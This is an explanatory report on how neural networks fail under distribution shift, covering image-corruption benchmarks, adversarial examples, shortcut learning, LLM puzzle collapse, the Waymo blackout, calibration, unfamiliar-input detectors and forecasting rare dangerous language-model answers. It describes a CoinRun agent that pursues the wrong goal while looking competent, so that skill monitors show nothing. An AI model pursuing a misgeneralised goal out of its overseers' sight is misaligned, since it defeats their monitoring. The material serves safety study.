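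A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it labels one way from those it labels another. Suppose that a network sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The pictures lie at varying distances from the boundary, following a bell curve with a mean of 2 units on the correct side and a standard deviation of 1. A few already lie on the wrong side. Now suppose that fog moves every picture a distance s towards the wrong side. The network's accuracy is

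Φ(2 − s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% |

Average accuracy falls smoothly as the shift grows, although the label for any one picture changes abruptly. A picture that started 1.3 units from the boundary gets the right label at a shift of 1.2 and the wrong one at 1.4. The decline in accuracy also steepens, so a straight line through the first two rows would give 80 per cent at a shift of 2, which is too high. Projecting a fatigue crack from its early growth is the same kind of mistake.

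The curve is smooth because the pictures start at different distances. If they all started close to 2 units away, with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy would still be 97.7 per cent at a shift of 1.8, then fall to 50 per cent at 2 and 2.3 per cent at 2.2.

An operator could take a drop in accuracy from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent as a warning that worse is coming, but only if the fog thickens slowly and somebody checks the labels. A car that drives into a fog bank can go from no shift to a shift of 2 in under a minute. Even a slow decline in average accuracy doesn't show which picture the network will misclassify next.

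### A robot with a sharp edge

*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) reports a sharp threshold for collisions in a simulation. A small network moved a robot 5 inches forwards or backwards every second. The robot had 100 seconds to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting an obstacle that crossed its path. In 100,000 random scenarios, it reached the goal 90.35 per cent of the time, ran out of time without colliding in 4.18 per cent, and collided in 5.47 per cent. Every collision happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

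O'Brien and colleagues then predicted how the network would perform under four new sets of conditions. They divided the scenarios into 1,000 boxes by the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance of the goal. They measured the rate of each outcome in each box and weighted it by how often that box's scenarios would occur under the new conditions. All their predictions came within 2 percentage points of the simulated results.

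By the same arithmetic, a change in the mix of goal distances can greatly change the predicted collision rate. If all the goals are nearer than 30 inches, the predicted rate is zero. Goals between 30 and 50 inches made up two fifths of the test scenarios and included all the collisions, so if every goal is in that range, the predicted rate is 5.47/0.4, or 13.7 per cent.

Once the researchers knew where the edge was, they could easily avoid it by capping the goal that the network received at 37.97 inches. Collisions fell to 0.007 per cent. Successes rose to 95.19 per cent because the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then usually travelled beyond the capped goal to the real one.

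This method needs at least one test in every box, so it can predict the effect of a new mix of familiar situations but not of a new situation, such as a goal 60 inches away. It was also used on scenarios that three numbers described completely, whereas a photograph contains many thousands. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose a way round the second problem. They compare how strongly the network's neurons respond in use and in testing, drop test examples until the two patterns roughly match, and measure performance on the remaining examples. They tried this on handwritten digits with an altered mix of numerals. Their method still relies on the original test set, so it can't estimate performance on a kind of picture that the test set lacks.

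### What happened to image classifiers

Most early measurements of accuracy under shift used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the corrupted pictures to test networks trained only on clean ones.

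AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabelled 43.5 per cent of clean pictures, and ResNet-50, from 2015, mislabelled 23.9 per cent, or 55 per cent as many. On corrupted pictures, ResNet-50 made 77 per cent as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over 15 types of corruption. The figure was 57 per cent for changes in brightness, so ResNet-50 kept nearly all its lead there, but 89 per cent for frosted-glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Their score adds up the errors at all five levels of severity, so it does not show whether accuracy fell steadily or all at once.

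A companion test, ImageNet-P, tracks a network's individual answers across sequences of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly. In one kind of sequence, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The researchers counted how often the network's answer changed from one frame to the next and found "surprising instability". The fog example oversimplifies this, because a real picture's label can change, change back and change again as the picture slides.

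Accuracy can also fall on uncorrupted inputs. Recht and others (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, although their ranking hardly changed. Koh and others (2021) assembled WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts between training and test data. On one of them, a network trained to detect cancer in tissue slides was 93 per cent accurate on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70 per cent accurate on slides from another hospital.

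Some of these losses are predictable. Suppose three networks have mean distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the boundary. Their accuracies on familiar pictures are 84.1, 97.7 and 99.9 per cent, and a shift of 1 reduces them to 50, 84.1 and 97.7 per cent. Converting each accuracy back to a distance on the bell curve and plotting "before" against "after" gives three points on a straight line.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and others, 2021) compared many models on several datasets, including ImageNetV2, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. When plotted on rescaled axes, accuracy on the shifted data often rose almost in a straight line with accuracy on the original data. Once researchers have measured some networks under a particular shift, they can therefore predict fairly well how another will do.

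The line did not fit the tissue slides or some corruptions of small pictures, where networks with similar scores on familiar data had very different scores on shifted data. In terms of the example, the same change of hospital moved some networks much further towards the boundary than others. An engineer also can't draw the line for a shift that nobody has measured, and the growth law for a crack has the same limit.

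These results no longer show how accurate current vision models are. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. CLIP and an older ResNet both scored 76 per cent on the standard ImageNet test, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP scored 60 per cent and the ResNet 25. Later models have trained on even broader collections. Part of the improvement comes from a smaller shift between training and test data, since sketches are not new to a network that has trained on them. The remaining failures are likely to involve rarer inputs, which makes them harder to test for.

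### Failure with almost no shift

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a picture that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and changed each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

Random noise of the same size as an attacker's change would be very unlikely to alter the network's answer, and geometry explains much of the difference. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so it can be changed in 150,528 independent directions. If the boundary between two answers is roughly flat nearby, a random change of total size r typically moves the picture only about r/√150,528, or r/388, towards or away from it. A change of the same size aimed straight at the boundary moves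 the picture the full distance r, so an attacker who can calculate that direction can use a change hundreds of times smaller than random noise would need.

Average accuracy under noise and resistance to attack are thus separate properties. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over common corruptions, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that changes below a certain size can cause. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. The two properties are still somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence that attackers had already defeated made a network considerably more stable under ordinary disturbances.

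Metal parts have no close equivalent to a network's weakness against deliberate attacks. A load below the fatigue limit is harmless from almost any direction, and engineers can add a margin for the worst case. For a network, the safety margin measured with random noise may be hundreds of times larger than the margin against a deliberate attack. Researchers have also struggled to build in a margin because new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences.

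### Why a good test score may not carry over

A network can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cows in a set of pictures stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. A network that looks only at the ground will score 95 per cent on test pictures from the same source. It will score 50 per cent on pictures in which half of the cows and half of the camels stand on grass and the rest stand on sand. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and others, 2020) collects many real examples. Fever played a similar role in the Michigan sepsis alert.

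The test score can't reveal the shortcut if the test pictures contain the same pattern. Training may also produce different rules that score equally well, a problem that D'Amour and others (2020) call underspecification. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies' accuracy was almost equal on ordinary ImageNet pictures but varied much more on some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Ordinary test scores would therefore give a developer almost no help in choosing the copy that copes best with, say, coarse pixels.

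An agent can keep its skills on unfamiliar inputs but use them for the wrong goal. Langosco and others (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the coin and going to the far right had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards did not favour the goal the developers wanted.

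This failure is particularly hard to monitor. A worn machine usually gets worse in several ways at once, and an operator can notice the vibration or the noise. The CoinRun agent still moved smoothly and rarely hit anything, so a monitor that tracked its skill would have shown no change.

### Drifting towards a constant answer

Networks sometimes respond predictably to unfamiliar inputs. Kang and others (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often moved towards a constant answer, close to the best one a network could give without using the input. If half the training pictures are dogs, a third are cats and a sixth are horses, that best answer is 50 per cent dog, 33 per cent cat and 17 per cent horse.

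Their explanation concerns the last layer, which computes

scores = Wh + b

where h is a list of features that earlier layers have extracted from the picture, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of fixed numbers called biases. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker features. As h shrinks towards zero, the scores approach b, which does not depend on the picture. Kang and others observed the drift on eight datasets and with different kinds of network and training objective.

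The finding is useful because developers can partly choose the constant. If they let a network decline to answer, and set the training penalties so that declining is the best choice without seeing the picture, the network may tend to decline when an input is very different from its training data.

A network can still label a fox "dog" with 99 per cent confidence. A fox has pointed ears, fur and four legs, so it can produce strong features for "dog", and the drift applies to inputs that produce weak ones. The drift is also only a tendency, and adversarial examples are a clear exception. The finding does not settle how far an operator can rely on a network's confidence under shift, but it does show that being far from the training data can be safer than being a moderate distance away, which is not how cracks or worn tyres behave.

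### Language models and larger puzzles

Language models have trained on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure which inputs are unfamiliar to them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao and others (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks. The tasks applied simple operations to strings of letters, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The models learned to write out their intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

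The models were almost perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on. They failed almost completely on some new combinations of operations, even when they had learned each operation separately, and they did worse on strings that were longer or shorter than those in training. Sometimes they wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new problems quickly restored their accuracy, which suggests that the training widened the range of familiar problems without giving the models a general method. The experiment gives unusually clean evidence about the effects of shift, but its models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and large models have trained on far more combinations.

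In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and other researchers at Apple (2025) tested commercial reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. They also did less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had room for more.

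A collapse like this does not have to mean that a model has suddenly lost an ability. Suppose that a model makes a mistake on one move in 1,000, whatever the size of the puzzle, and that any mistake spoils the solution. Its chance of success is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
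| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Adding four disks lowers the score from 77 to 2 per cent, even though accuracy on each move stays the same, because each extra disk doubles the length of the task. This is another example of Ord's constant hazard.

Alex Lawsen, who credited the Claude Opus model as a co-author, raised two other objections in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). First, the longest solutions would have exceeded the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, they did well. Second, the puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so failing those versions did not show a weakness in the models.

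Neither objection explains all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and others suggested that examples of the larger river puzzles may be scarce on the internet, which would make this a failure under distribution shift. Also, writing a program tests whether a model knows the method, not whether it can carry it out for hundreds of moves.

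*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a retest later in 2025, supported part of each side's argument. The researchers let models solve the tower a few moves at a time, which avoided long outputs, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks. When they removed the impossible river puzzles, however, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

The models in the original test all date from early 2025 or before, so the sizes at which they collapsed are a poor guide to current models. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in a single turn, slightly more steps than an 11-disk tower requires. Adding numbers is not the same as moving disks, but the result does not fit a fixed ceiling of a few hundred steps. The warning about averages seems likely to remain valid. On a long procedure, a small and steady error rate can look like competence at one size and incompetence at a slightly larger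 one.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. These taxis combine neural networks with other software and remote staff, so the incident shows how a whole system responded to an unfamiliar situation.

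Dark traffic lights were already familiar to Waymo's cars. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote member of staff to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but the number of simultaneous requests was new.

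At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants. That was the number on duty at any given time for the whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that just over 800 cars entered the affected area.

A modest rise in requests from cars can cause long delays. Suppose that each of 70 assistants can answer one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait almost nine minutes, or longer if it is blocking a car that someone else needs to move. Each car may be behaving as designed, but 800 cars with the same software tend to run into the same problem at the same time, as Ariane 5's two navigation units did.

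During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, according to the company's data. That is about two stops for every car in the area. People had to move more than 60 of the vehicles by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

CBS News gives a different cause: the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile phone network failed. It also reports Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed, and both may have happened. A complete loss of contact would not explain why the cars coped at first and then waited longer and longer for answers. That pattern fits a backlog better, although the evidence for it comes mainly from Waymo.

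The backlog could have served as a warning sign. Waymo told the hearing that its cars handled the early part of the blackout without much trouble and that requests built up towards evening. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling reporters that it was serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5.46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and at 6 p.m. Waymo paused the service. The electricity company's forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo also wanted passengers to finish their journeys. Waymo therefore had hours of warning from its fleet, though a passenger might have had none. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that his car kept moving through quieter streets and then stopped without notice at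 a busy junction, a minute from his destination.

### Whether stopping is a safe failure

Stopping was probably safer for the people inside than crossing a busy junction under uncertainty. The same passenger told Fortune that it was "better safe than sorry". But other drivers had to swerve around cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and buses and fire engines got stuck behind those cars. The city's emergency staff rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Whether the failure was safe depends on which function is considered, as it did for the leaking pipe at Summer.

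Engineers classify automated cars partly by whether they can reach a "minimal risk condition" on their own when they can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this term needs a minimum standard. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition while it waits for help, he places it in level 4, the category for cars that need no human to take over. If it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3. He also points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

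Pulling over to the kerb would meet that standard better than stopping in a lane, but even a good place to stop can fill up. A safety case that relies on stopping therefore has to cover how many cars may stop at once, as well as what one car does. The engineer Philip Koopman told Reuters that, after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). An earthquake might also knock out the phone network and block roads with rubble.

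Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation. It also told the city that it had set up a form of triage for urgent requests, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the county transport authority (SFCTA). These changes should prevent another such backlog. But the confirmation also guarded against a car's own mistakes, so dropping it makes each car's judgement at a dark junction matter more.

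Making a car less willing to stop can cause the opposite failure, where it keeps driving when it should stop. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state imposed the ban in November 2026 after three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone and another reportedly failed to obey a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The company had also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software fault led some of them to drive into standing water. Later that month, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco and several robotaxis could not get through. They caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

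This does not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on an ordinary day. Waymo told the hearing that in San Francisco its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. That figure is an average over the conditions the cars have met so far. A blackout barely changes it, because stopped cars seldom injure anyone directly, and it doesn't include delays to fire engines. California has started to address those delays separately, with a rule that will penalise companies whose robotaxis block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

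## Does a network show signs before it fails?

Waymo had hours of warning because its backlog built up across hundreds of cars. A single network has no backlog, and its weights are the same before and after a mistake. Any equivalent of the leak would have to appear in the network's outputs, its internal calculations, or statistics over many inputs. A useful sign has to be measurable, appear early enough for someone to act, and be right often enough that people keep acting on it.

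### Warnings and alarms

The leak at Summer began months before anyone found it, and even then the pipe was not about to break. By contrast, most of the signs researchers have studied in networks concern the input the network is handling at that moment. If a network labels a fox "dog" and a detector flags the picture as strange, both happen within a fraction of a second. The flag signals a failure already under way and gives no information about the next picture.

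An alarm can still prevent harm if the system has something to fall back on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, mention other sensors and a doctor who checks the diagnosis as fallbacks. A hospital can hold a flagged scan until a radiologist is free the next morning. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 16 metres to stop under firm braking, so an alarm may help if the obstacle is 40 metres ahead but comes too late at 10 metres. In the inequality T + R < W, a detector that checks every input makes T almost zero, and W is then the time the rest of the system can safely wait.

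### Confidence far from the training data

The easiest potential warning sign to obtain is the confidence that a classifier already reports, which is the largest of its softmax percentages. Hein and colleagues proved that in a very common type of network, this confidence can rise as inputs become stranger, when it would need to fall to be a good gauge.

Their proof covers ReLU networks, which replace negative totals with zero. It has four steps:

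1. Each neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero. While no neuron switches between the two, the whole network is one linear formula.
2. There are only finitely many combinations of switches, so the possible inputs fall into finitely many regions, each with its own formula. The regions have flat sides and no dents.
3. Multiplying every number in an input by a growing factor α moves the input outwards in a straight line. A straight line can't re-enter a region of this shape after leaving it, so the input eventually stays in one region for good.
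4. In that last region every score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore widens without limit, and softmax turns a wide gap into near certainty.

Suppose there are two labels and the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by 0.2α. The confidence in "dog" is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2α)), which is 55 per cent when α is 1, 88 per cent when it is 10 and 99.8 per cent when it is 30. Confidence keeps rising towards 100 per cent as α grows unless two labels have scores that change in exactly the same way, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

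Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on several collections of pictures, including CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. For CIFAR-10 the median factor was 8.1. When they cut the pixel values back to the range allowed in a real picture, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of these noise pictures.

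Kang and others, by contrast, found that networks often drift towards a constant, cautious answer on unfamiliar inputs. The two results are compatible because the inputs differ from the training data in different ways. Scaling up an input strengthens the features the network extracts from it, whereas the unfamiliar pictures in Kang's tests tended to produce weaker features. An operator who knows only that an input is far from the training data therefore can't tell whether the network's confidence will rise or fall.

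### Calibration under shift

Confidence also has to be accurate on inputs closer to the training data. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network gives 60 answers at 95 per cent confidence and gets 90 per cent of them right, then gives 40 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 50 per cent right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points.

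Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this error on pictures with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They compared an ordinary network with two remedies, temperature scaling and an ensemble. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar pictures. Their ensemble averages the answers of ten networks, each trained from a different random start.

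| Calibration error (percentage points) | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's confidence differed from its accuracy by almost 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar pictures and mild corruption but much less well on severe corruption. On advertising data with randomly altered entries, temperature scaling was slightly worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

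Even ensembles had trouble with new classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes. Among answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, the best method was right less than 65 per cent of the time.

A plant can allow for a known error in its leak detectors by adding a margin. A network's confidence is supposed to show when inputs differ from the training data, but the error in that confidence grows as the inputs differ more. A margin set on data similar to the training data will therefore be too small for the unfamiliar inputs, where a warning is most needed.

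### What language models state and what probes find

A language model can state its confidence, for example by writing that it is 90 per cent sure. Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the network as it answers and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

A model's stated confidence is usually too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion weights reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the same questions could partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

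*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that predicts events. When the model stated a probability of 93 per cent, it was right 70 per cent of the time, and when it stated 75 per cent, it was right 44 per cent of the time. A probe that read the model's internal activations had a calibration error of 4.4 points, against 9.3 for the stated probabilities. But the two were equally good at ranking answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, each gave the right answer the higher score about 76 per cent of the time.

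*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that models have a usable internal signal but fail to express it. Its method reads the internal estimate and adjusts the network's activity so that the model's stated confidence matches it. This cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence and confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. This could be useful for safety, since declining is one of the simplest fallbacks.

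It is less clear whether probes stay reliable on unfamiliar questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a probe trained on one set of trivia questions on several others. On one new set, the probe's calibration hardly changed, while the error in stated confidence more than doubled. The probe did less well on two more sets, including the one where the models answered the fewest questions correctly. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes' advantage did not consistently carry over to new kinds of coding and factual questions.

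A probe also learns from examples, so unfamiliar inputs can make both it and the network it monitors unreliable. Most of these tests used fairly small models, and the figures may differ for the largest commercial ones. On current evidence, a probe is a better warning of failure than the model's self-reports, but its calibration needs checking on each new kind of question.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

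A detector can ignore whether an answer is right and ask only whether the input is unfamiliar. The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence as a score:

1. Developers run familiar pictures, kept out of training, through the network and record its confidence on each.
2. They set a threshold that 95 per cent of these pictures exceed.
3. In use, the detector flags any picture that falls below the threshold.

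Hein and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR-10 network. The detector missed 78 per cent of pictures of house numbers and 72 per cent of pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. They then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise that confidence. After retraining, the detector missed only 12 per cent of the house numbers but still missed 71 per cent of the CIFAR-100 pictures. The network was no worse at its original task. A fox shown to a network trained on cats, dogs and horses is more like the CIFAR-100 pictures than the house numbers, so the retraining would probably not help much.

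Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this kind of error follows from the method. A network trained on cats but not foxes may classify a blurred photograph of a cat with low confidence and a fox with high confidence. Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, but an unusual cat can be farther away than a fox. They found that larger models, more data and training on examples of strange inputs did not remove the problem.

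No detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input, according to a proof by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar inputs, gets ever closer to the best available detector as its training data grows, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are.

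An example shows why this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that one dog picture in ten and one fox picture in ten come out as the same orange blur, and that the training data contains dogs but no foxes. If 1 per cent of the pictures the detector receives in use are foxes, a blur is nearly always a dog, and the best detector accepts it. If 99 per cent are foxes, the best detector rejects it. The training data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell from it which case applies, and more pictures of dogs will not help.

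Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. The training pictures are only a sample of the familiar ones, and unfamiliar inputs may begin just beyond them. Without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But with one familiar class, the algorithm must also be able to represent almost all of the astronomically many ways to divide those photographs into familiar and unfamiliar.

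The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but a detector may still work well on a particular job. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable in some narrower settings, such as when unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detectors work reasonably well in practice and call the earlier theory highly pessimistic. Several of the negative results become positive under their weaker definition of learnability, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This definition may be less useful for a safety case, because the developers might not know how much data they need.

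### Why most alarms may be false

A detector that performs well in tests can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 16 per cent of its 590 alarms are real.

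This assumes a far better detector than the one Hein and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, which caught 28 or 29 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. With that detector, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be real. An alarm can also be correct but unnecessary, because networks often give the right answer to an unfamiliar input. If each alarm goes to a person, as Waymo's requests did, that person spends most of their time on inputs that need no help.

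If a second detector's mistakes were independent of the first's, acting only when both sound would leave about 90 real alarms and 25 false ones, raising the share of real alarms to 78 per cent. But as with repeated inspections for cracks, two detectors that read the same network may tend to make the same mistakes.

The total number of alarms can reveal a shift in the inputs even when single alarms are uninformative. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the detector in the example would sound 950 times per 10,000 inputs instead of 590. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 25. On a busy system, an operator could notice the rise within a day and investigate before the share grew further. The rising count is a precursor in the engineering sense, but it gives warning only if the shift builds up over many inputs.

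### Estimating accuracy without labels

A rise in alarms doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. Measuring this normally requires correct labels, which may take weeks to collect. Baek and others (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, proposed using disagreement between networks instead, because two networks can be compared on new pictures without labels.

The method builds on the straight line that Miller and others found between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. Baek and others found that where this line exists, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 97.7 per cent of familiar pictures and 84.1 per cent of new ones, which are 2 and 1 on the bell-curve scale. A second pair agrees on 84.1 and 50 per cent, or 1 and 0. Agreement falls by one unit for both pairs, so the method predicts that accuracy will too. A network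 with 93.3 per cent accuracy on familiar pictures, or 1.5, would fall to 0.5, or 69.1 per cent.

Identical copies of a network would always agree, so their agreement would reveal nothing about their accuracy. Different networks can also agree because they have learned the same shortcut. If they all identify cows by the grass, they will all mistake a camel on grass for a cow. Baek and others found that when the straight line for accuracy no longer holds, the line for agreement tends not to hold either, which gives an operator some indication of when to distrust the estimate.

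Cheng and colleagues call their method of reweighting old test results a "leading measure", a term that self-driving car researchers use for indicators available before a crash. They point out that safety can change even when every input is familiar. For example, O'Brien's robot would collide more often on a day with more distant goals, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs should not go off. Monitoring the mix of inputs catches this kind of change.

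### Forecasting the worst answer

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict a failure before it has happened. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and see no dangerous answer, then release it to people who send millions. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a query it refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer another time. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it by asking the same query many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probabilities the model gives to each word in it.

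They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size. If p is that probability, then −ln p shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. In an invented example where it halves each time:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
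| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see no dangerous answer. By measuring the probability of a dangerous answer to each query, the developer could still get the first two rows, then use the law to calculate the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records.

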